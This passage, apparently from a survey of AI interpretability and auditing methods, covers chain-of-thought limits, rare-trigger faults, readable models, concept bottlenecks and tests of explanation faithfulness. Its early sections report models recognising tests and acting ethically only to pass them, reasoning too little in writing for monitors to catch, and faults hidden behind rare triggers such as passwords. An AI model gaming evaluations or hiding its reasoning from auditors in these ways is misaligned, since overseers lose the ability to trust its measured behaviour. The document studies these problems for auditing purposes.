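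Astra passed the first of these milestones in 2026 and may have reached the second. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the questions, so few were hard enough to show its limit. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which likely contributes to this result. In this design, activations pass through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes the next token.

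As Lindsey noted, Claude Mythos 5.2 also solves more problems without written steps than its predecessors. This affects the public too, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos and the widely available Fable as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Ward and colleagues measured what models could do without writing out their reasoning, which doesn't show how much they actually leave out. They thought three minutes of human reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not for long-term plotting. Twenty-five minutes would allow much more. Written reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat is still strong evidence for an auditor, but the absence of a plan in the text is becoming weaker evidence that none exists. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors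 need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

### Rare triggers

Behavioural tests can miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in a million cases, 54,000 tests would miss it about 95% of the time. A model that handled 100 million requests a day would still produce it about 100 times daily. The problem is worse if the trigger is something testers would never write, such as a particular password.

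Auditors who favour behavioural testing can reply that automated search concentrates on prompts that have already produced suspicious responses, rather than choosing prompts at random. Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, partly to find misaligned behaviour that earlier tests missed.

Looking inside a model during an ordinary conversation may also reveal no sign of a fault that the conversation did not trigger, because activations exist only for a particular input. Anthropic has some of the most advanced tools for looking inside models, yet its *Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about severe faults that depend on context than about pervasive ones. It rates unknown pervasive misalignment as very unlikely, but for the context-dependent kind it claims only that the expected harm is low. It also lists as a limitation that such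 faults may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural evidence clearly failed in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues recount that the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team used a steering vector for test awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

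The 8% is an imprecise measure of how the model behaves in real use, because steering can have side effects and several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. But the experiment did show that the 0% was misleading, and running it required access to activations. Nanda's team cites the case to support its own advice, since the method that worked was very simple and sparse autoencoders did no better.

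Newer models recognise tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge using internal readouts concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and adds that a model that behaves the same either way would pose no problem for testers.

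Testers could measure part of this effect with a paired test, presenting the same scenario with and without signs that it is artificial. They can also base scenarios on real work, as OpenAI did with its Codex tasks. Nanda and colleagues doubt that realism will be enough in the long run, because convincing test data is very hard to construct. They see steering as a useful complement.

### Same outputs, different routes

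Behavioural tests may also fail to distinguish two models that compute their answers differently. Suppose a second loan network deducts 3 points from everyone in district 1. In a paired test on applicants with an income of 3, both networks would give the same results. Reading h2 would reveal the difference, but someone testing only behaviour would have to think of varying the income. Finding the right variation is much harder when the input is a long conversation.

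In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Leo Gao defends the attempt to understand networks fully, arguing that understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. Nanda and colleagues do not dispute that such understanding would be valuable, but they see pursuing it as one bet among several and would judge that work by its results on practical tasks.

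If the two networks made the same decision about every possible applicant, an auditor concerned only with harm would have no reason to prefer either. A bank that planned to retrain one of them on new data would still want to know how it worked, because the same training could change the two networks differently.

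## The case for building models that can be read directly

A bank that wants to know how its scoring model works could choose one simple enough to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks banks, courts and hospitals should do this for any decision with serious consequences. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she objects to the common practice of using a black box model and explaining it afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

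### Explanations as second models

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's outputs. If it reproduced all of them, it could replace the black box, so any explanation that doesn't match it fully is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether their case is one of them.

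Suppose an analyst explains the loan network with the rule "refuse everyone from district 1". Among applicants with a debt of 1 and incomes of 2, 3, 4 or 5, this rule matches the network's decisions for all four in district 0 but not for the two richer ones in district 1. The rule "refuse anyone from district 1 with an income below 4" matches all eight decisions. If every applicant had a debt of 1 and one of these incomes, the bank could replace the network with this second rule. But the network also refuses an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 4, whose score is 0 in either district, and the rule would grant that loan.

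An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features than the model does. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

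Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to models that imitate other models, not to a single intervention. Moving the refused applicant to district 0 raises the score by exactly 3, and no second model is involved. She objects that partial accounts like this leave out too much. In one of her examples, a heatmap of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute".

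Complexity also causes mistakes in practice. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see it at once if they could read the model.

### Many good models for one dataset

The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age, debt or number of arrests. Her best-known example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

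share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a further rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place. Using data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this model of who will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
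3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), rule lists from CORELS were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The standard deviations were nearly two percentage points, so the two were about equally accurate. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that keeping COMPAS secret brought no gain in accuracy, but it does not test deep models.

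A loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO provides a closer test. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies of 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network, 72.3% for boosted trees (a combination of many decision trees) and 73.8% for a readable model that adds up a few small sub-scores. A single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. These differences are also small enough to be noise. FICO had released the data for a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, because the organisers did not expect a readable model to do as well.

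Rudin's explanation is that a dataset often has many nearly equally good models. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give four different accounts of one killing. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest possible:

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the class of models, L is the error, f* is the best model in the class, and θ is the extra error the analyst will accept. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain simple models. Suppose every complicated model is within a small distance δ of a simple one, as a shallow decision tree may closely match a deeper one. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model whose error is within θ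 of the best model's.

Noise helps make the set of near-best models large. Suppose 60% of people with a certain record are arrested again, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 40%. No model can be expected to be right about more than 60% of new cases in this group, and a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone in it already achieves that. A more complicated model can only fit chance patterns in the training data. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that analysts respond to this overfitting by switching to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the models perform close to the best.

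The models in a Rashomon set are about equally accurate but can rely on different information. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one credit-risk estimate in the FICO data, error rose by 18% for the boosted trees but only 1% for the readable additive model. An auditor who finds that one model relies on a feature therefore cannot assume that every accurate model must use it. An algorithm listed the 1,365 best small decision trees for the Florida data, and a court could choose among them for fairness as well as accuracy. But a readable model can still be unfair. The CORELS rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black people than for white people.

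The claim's reliance on noise also limits where it applies. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, where the input largely settles the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. The same reasoning explains why a simple model can match a black box at predicting loan defaults but still explain the black box poorly. Unlike defaults, a fixed model's outputs are not noisy, so each simplification makes the explanation less accurate.

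Rudin proposed in 2018 that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task. She acknowledges that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies would lose income from secret models. She also argues that a well-designed readable model might find the same hidden patterns that black boxes are credited with finding, and would let people see them.

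### Concept bottlenecks

For images and text, researchers have tried to make parts of deep models readable. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, works in two stages:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

In a concept bottleneck model, a deep network turns the input into a list of concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour or beak shape. A simple function, often a weighted sum, then computes the answer from the concepts alone. If the model mistakes a black wing for a brown one, a user can correct that concept and see how the answer changes. In the standard design, this correction leaves the other concepts unchanged. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) changes this so that confirming a black crown also makes a black throat more likely. Its model correctly identified 72.4% of birds in a standard collection of photographs, compared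 with about 67% for standard bottleneck models.

The second stage may use information that the concept names do not cover, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a bank builds a model with a single concept, "can afford the repayments", expressed as a probability. After training, the first stage might output 0.92 for solvent applicants from district 0 and 0.91 for equally solvent ones from district 1. If the second stage refuses anyone below 0.915, the district determines the outcome, although an auditor would read both values as "can afford it". A "hard" bottleneck prevents this by rounding each concept to 0 or 1, but it discards the difference between a clear case and a doubtful one.

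Leakage does not lower accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes checking for it directly by training two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concept labels and the other from the model's concept values. If the second does better, the model's values contain information that the true labels do not.

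Stopping leakage can lower accuracy, because a fixed list of concepts rarely covers everything a task requires. Some designs let information bypass the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing the bypass can substantially reduce accuracy. Others represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this may increase leakage.

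Even a hard bottleneck makes only the second stage readable. The first stage is still an ordinary deep network, and it could output "cannot afford the repayments" because of where an applicant lives. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the concepts it outputs with the facts.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks, which Rudin's group developed, classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. During training, the network selects typical patches for each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. For a new image it computes

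score for a class = Σ (weight of prototype × similarity of the best-matching patch)

The network computes its answer from the prototypes and similarities, so nobody has to construct an explanation afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, which is her main evidence that readable models need not be less accurate, even on vision tasks.

However, the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a user can see that it matched two throats but not whether it did so because of colour, texture or lighting. Heatmaps have the same limitation.

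### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead let the model develop its own concepts but gave it few connections for mixing them. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks.

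For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held the rest of the model at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

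One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number from it, which determines the closing mark.

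Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. Both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability made these errors. Correctly predicting an unknown fault is stronger evidence of understanding than producing a small diagram.

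A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, even though the circuits were chosen because they looked simple.

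### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried to make a much larger model readable at lower cost. Its Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and fills in blanked-out tokens in blocks instead of writing strictly from left to right. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the last layer's vector into three parts before choosing a token:

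final vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The score for each possible token is a weighted sum of the final vector's entries, so it splits exactly into the same three parts. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts, and the model learned about three times as many unnamed ones by itself.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, and five comparable models ranged from 27.9% to 55.4%. Most of the other models had used far more computation, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of readability on performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. They found a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with computation,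 and no sign that the penalty grew with scale.

It is less clear how much of the model people can read. In the instruction-trained version, named and unnamed concepts together account for 89% of the size of the contributions to a token's score. Removing the remainder would have raised that share to 100%, but the researchers kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it. Instruction training also increased the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which makes it harder to attribute an output to one or the other.

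Guide Labs says in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model can trace any token to its input context, to human concepts and to its training data. In the technical report, however, Madsen and colleagues describe a tool that retrieves training passages similar to the output, and they do not present this as a causal account.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that the concepts enter only after the model's final hidden states, so the model might appear readable even though the named concepts do not drive its decisions. The concepts do affect the output, since the model computes its token scores from them. But most of the computation happens in the earlier layers, which are an ordinary transformer. If Steerling worked backwards from a user's answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the cosine, the list of concepts might show what the answer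 was about but not how the model reached it.

### What readable models can replace

None of the leading general-purpose models works in these ways. Some recent designs, such as the recurrent depth reported for GPT-6 Astra, may be harder to read. These models do not refute Rudin's argument, because a bank does not need a general-purpose model to score loans from a table. She and her colleagues also allow exceptions where nobody has a practical way to build a readable model. Her argument is strong for lending and criminal risk, but it offers little help to someone auditing a chatbot or a coding agent.

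Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge. The ordinary model then became much more likely to produce the other mark. Auditors might be able to build such a stand-in for a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. But the stand-in would be a second model, so it would face Rudin's objection that the readable model gives the wrong explanation wherever the two disagree.

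## Does a trace show what the model actually computes?

Rudin objects that a stand-in model gives wrong explanations wherever it disagrees with the original, and the same objection applies to traces. A heatmap, a circuit or a verbal description is much simpler than the computation behind it. It is faithful only if the conclusions an auditor draws from it about the model's behaviour are true. For example, a heatmap centred on the lungs would satisfy a radiologist, but it would be unfaithful if the classifier had used the lettering in the corner of the X-ray.

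Nobody has a complete, readable account of a large model to check a trace against, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They remove what the trace marks as important and measure the effect on the output, or they randomise the model's weights and see whether the trace changes. They also build test cases where they know in advance what a faithful method should find.

### Removing the important inputs

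For the refused loan applicant, gradient times input gave +15 to income, −2 to debt and −9 to the district code. Suppose an auditor removes the inputs one at a time by setting each to 0. The score changes from 1 to −12 without income, to 3 without debt and to 4 without the district code.

| Input | Attribution | Change in score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +15 | −13 |
| Debt | −2 | +2 |
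| District | −9 | +3 |

The attributions rank the inputs correctly by size, so a test that checked only the ranking would pass them, even though the attribution for district is three times its actual effect.

Bykov and colleagues tested image heatmaps with pixel-flipping, a removal test in which they replaced the most relevant pixels with random values and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell. Their most cautious heatmaps mark a pixel as relevant only if its relevance is positive in 95% of the altered networks. These heatmaps identified the most important pixels more accurately than ordinary relevance propagation did, which is some evidence that stable attributions tend to be more faithful.

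The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the missing input. A photograph full of random pixels looks unlike the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies the remove-and-retrain test to its own heatmaps. This test avoids the problem by deleting the top-ranked pixels from the training images and training new classifiers on what remains. If accuracy drops sharply, those pixels contained useful information. But the new classifiers are different models, so the test reveals more about the data than about what the original classifier computed.

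### Randomising the weights

A method that explains what a model has learned should give a different result when the learned weights are removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on several image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

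When the model's weights were randomized, heatmaps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, gave almost the same heatmap even when every weight was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation. Their heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a model.

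With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after the team randomised several blocks, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input (or by its distance from a reference), which leaves an imprint of the image. In the loan network, gradient times input gives the district code of anyone in district 0 an attribution of 0, whatever the weights are. The black background of a handwritten digit gets 0 for the same reason, so the digit stands out in the heatmap of any network, trained or not.

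Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant. They point out that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and an explanation stayed the same, it could not be about the link between scans and diagnoses.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could produce such results. A typical test photograph has one object in the middle. A random network preserves much of the image's structure, so its heatmap may highlight the object, and a faithful heatmap of the trained network may do the same. To know in advance which part of an image mattered, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from one group of classes. Guided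 backpropagation highlighted both halves for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so the method does depend on the weights, at least on some tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised further objections to the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The team included Lapuschkin, Müller and Samek, whose relevance propagation had scored poorly on the test. They proved that pure noise scores close to the best possible on the usual measure of similarity between heatmaps, so a noisy method can pass because it is noisy. They also noted that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake out both before and after randomisation. When they blurred parts of the image instead, guided backpropagation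 and relevance propagation clearly outperformed the gradient-based methods that had done better under randomisation.

Intact lower layers do not explain why some heatmaps barely changed even after every layer was randomised. The critics accept that a faithful method must depend on the model, and dispute only what the test can establish. If a heatmap barely changes, it may reflect the image alone, but a large change doesn't show that the heatmap is faithful, because a noisy heatmap can also change a lot. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the test, but only as a complementary diagnostic.

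### What attributions cannot settle

Integrated gradients and Shapley values come with mathematical guarantees, which is why DeGrave's team chose a method of this kind for their X-ray study. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these guarantees do not help with some of the questions people most want to answer. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear:

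complete: sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f over the reference inputs

linear: if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), input i gets the attribution it would get from fᵢ alone

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorem concerns how the output responds when one input varies around its actual value, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a score. It requires that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

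Consider two new networks, A and B, whose scores depend only on income and change in straight lines between the values shown:

| Income | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in network A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Score in network B | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose an applicant has an income of 3 and the reference income is 1. In both networks, the reference scores 0 and the applicant scores 4. Income is the only input that affects the score, so a complete and linear method has to attribute +4 to it in both. But a pay rise would help the applicant in network A and hurt them in network B. An adviser who knows only the +4 must give the same advice in both cases, so the advice will be wrong in one of them.

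The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the applicant and any number, the class contains a model with that behaviour and that number as its attribution. It follows that every rule for inferring the behaviour from the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the probability that it correctly indicates that a model lacks it. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, and no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a better trade-off.

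To see whether the worst-case result matters for the networks people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well explanation methods could predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate input, so they are weaker evidence about audits that look at whole regions, such as the source tag on the horse photographs.

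The theorem does not cover several cases. If the model is linear, all the standard methods recover its behaviour. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer. A comparison with the reference is also reliable when only one input differs, because completeness then makes the attribution equal to the change in output. The −3 for the refused applicant's district is therefore exact. Questions about nearby values do not arise for a code that can only be 0 or 1.

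For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether an input matters within some range, an auditor can try n random values in that range and check whether the output changes. This never produces a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

Here δ is the size of the range, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With a range of 5%, an output change of 1% and a maximum slope of 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is still practical for many models, which supports the case for starting with tests of behaviour, as some auditors would.

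*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are strongly correlated. The proof uses the Rashomon effect. If salary and bank deposits carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on salary and another mostly on deposits. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or leave the two inputs unranked. An auditor of a single fixed model does not need a stable ranking, but a bank that retrains its model every month should expect the ranking to change even if accuracy does not.

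### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Another language model described a sample of features from each autoencoder, then tried to use each description to identify the tokens that activated the feature. Its scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models.

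Random networks may give readable features because text is already structured. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network can preserve this pattern for the autoencoder to find. Giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred destroyed the pattern, and the scores fell to about chance. The autoencoder may therefore describe a random network faithfully while capturing structure from the input rather than anything the network learned.

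Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Average readability scores don't capture this difference, so an auditor needs to look at what a feature responds to and compare it with features from a random copy.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance, yet three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequently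 active, which is discouraging for an auditor looking for a rare fault.

They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some components at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features produces precise changes in the model's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Good scores, even on a test that involves interventions, are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. The result does not show that trained features are meaningless, because the rest of each autoencoder could still learn.

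### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who trace circuits intervene on the model, hoping to rule out false accounts of its computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether only one account passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough to list every candidate account. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

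A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check succeeds. These procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps, so an auditor might hope to tell them apart by looking inside the network.

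The researchers first searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85 such circuits, averaging about 536 consistent interpretations each of what their units were doing. They then started instead from two candidate procedures and looked for units that matched the intermediate steps. Using interchange interventions, the test Geiger proposed, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. Most of these accounts were incompatible with one another.

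The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because each task had fewer spare units. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Language models are very different from these networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could shrink at scale, but they argue that someone would need to show why it should. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because several may be equally simple, and a circuit with one more unit than another is not obviously wrong.

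### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and with enough comparisons, some will look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same French research unit as the circuit study, shows that similar artefacts occur in explanations of AI. A probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, with better than chance accuracy, whether film reviews were positive or negative. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the simplest artefacts but cannot help when several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

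The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation e is a simpler model that answers some set of questions about the original, and its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The loan network shows why the choice of questions matters. For the eight applicants with a debt of 1 and incomes from 2 to 5, the rule "refuse anyone from district 1 with an income below 4" has an error of 0. But so does "refuse anyone from district 1 whose income is less than four times their debt", because every debt in the sample is 1. The two rules disagree about an applicant from district 1 with an income of 5 and a debt of 2. The network gives this applicant a score of 6 and grants the loan, which rules out the version with debt. More questions about the original eight applicants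 would never have separated them.

An auditor who follows the proposal would state which questions the explanation is meant to answer and report how much error remains. If several explanations fit, the auditor would report all of them. The auditor would also give each result an error bar and test it against a rival hypothesis, for example by running the same analysis on a random network. With B random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough for a p-value below the conventional 0.05. Other comparisons, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the activations of one layer, take little compute even for large models.

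This framework is tentative, and it does not make an ambiguous question answerable. An auditor can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, although readers can see the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce a hypothesis. A heatmap that leads someone to notice a source tag is useful if a later experiment confirms the tag's effect.

### Which failures are general

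Ambiguity affects attributions, probes, autoencoders and circuits for different reasons. With attributions, probes and autoencoders, many explanations fit the same observations, and restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. Circuit searches and other causal methods need more varied interventions, because a network may contain several parts that are each enough to produce the output. A model simple enough to read in full avoids the ambiguity because its formula is the computation. A concept bottleneck avoids it only in its second stage.

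Some heatmaps, probes, autoencoders, circuit searches and interchange interventions also give plausible results on random networks, although the plain gradient and GradCAM passed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The impossibility theorem applies only to complete and linear attributions. Other failures are specific to certain kinds of trace, such as invented detail in verbal descriptions, influences missing from written reasoning, and error nodes in attribution graphs. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so an auditor should be more careful with a trace from someone who has an interest in the result.

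### Interventions, narrower claims and review

Interventions are still the best way to address most of these doubts, provided that we claim only what the experiment tested. Patching h2 raises the refused applicant's score by 3 whichever account of the network is right. Swapping the X-ray markers changed the classifier's output whether or not the heatmaps were faithful in other respects. Interventions are less able to prove a complete account of a network, as the 159 perfect matches for XOR show.

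Their results also depend on the auditor's setup. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) warns that a badly chosen contrasting prompt can push activations outside their normal range, and that measuring raw scores instead of probabilities can change which components rank highest. In the loan network, taken one at a time, the hidden units that mattered for the applicant with an income of 4 looked important when measured by the score but irrelevant when measured by the decision.

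Another reply is that explanations need not be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model could take the same view. An auditor can then claim only what holds in all the surviving accounts, such as that the district lowered this applicant's score. The rest of the computation remains ambiguous, because asking fewer questions rules out fewer accounts. Someone who wants to know how the model will behave in new conditions may still need to choose between the remaining accounts.

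Lan and colleagues want the field to review such claims more systematically. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. Much of the information that could settle these disputes, including failed replications and small counterexamples, is scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages.

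They propose a public platform where researchers could post these results and revise their assessments at any time, alongside ordinary peer review. It would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which claims are in doubt when an experiment or assumption fails. Over time, the community would turn common lessons into guidelines, such as running every method on a random model and reporting the cases where it failed. Biologists already have minimum reporting rules of this kind for gene-expression experiments. Lan and colleagues say that a study could follow every guideline and still be wrong, and that auditors should not rely on such a system until researchers have tested and refined it.

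## Do explanations help people find faults they did not suspect?

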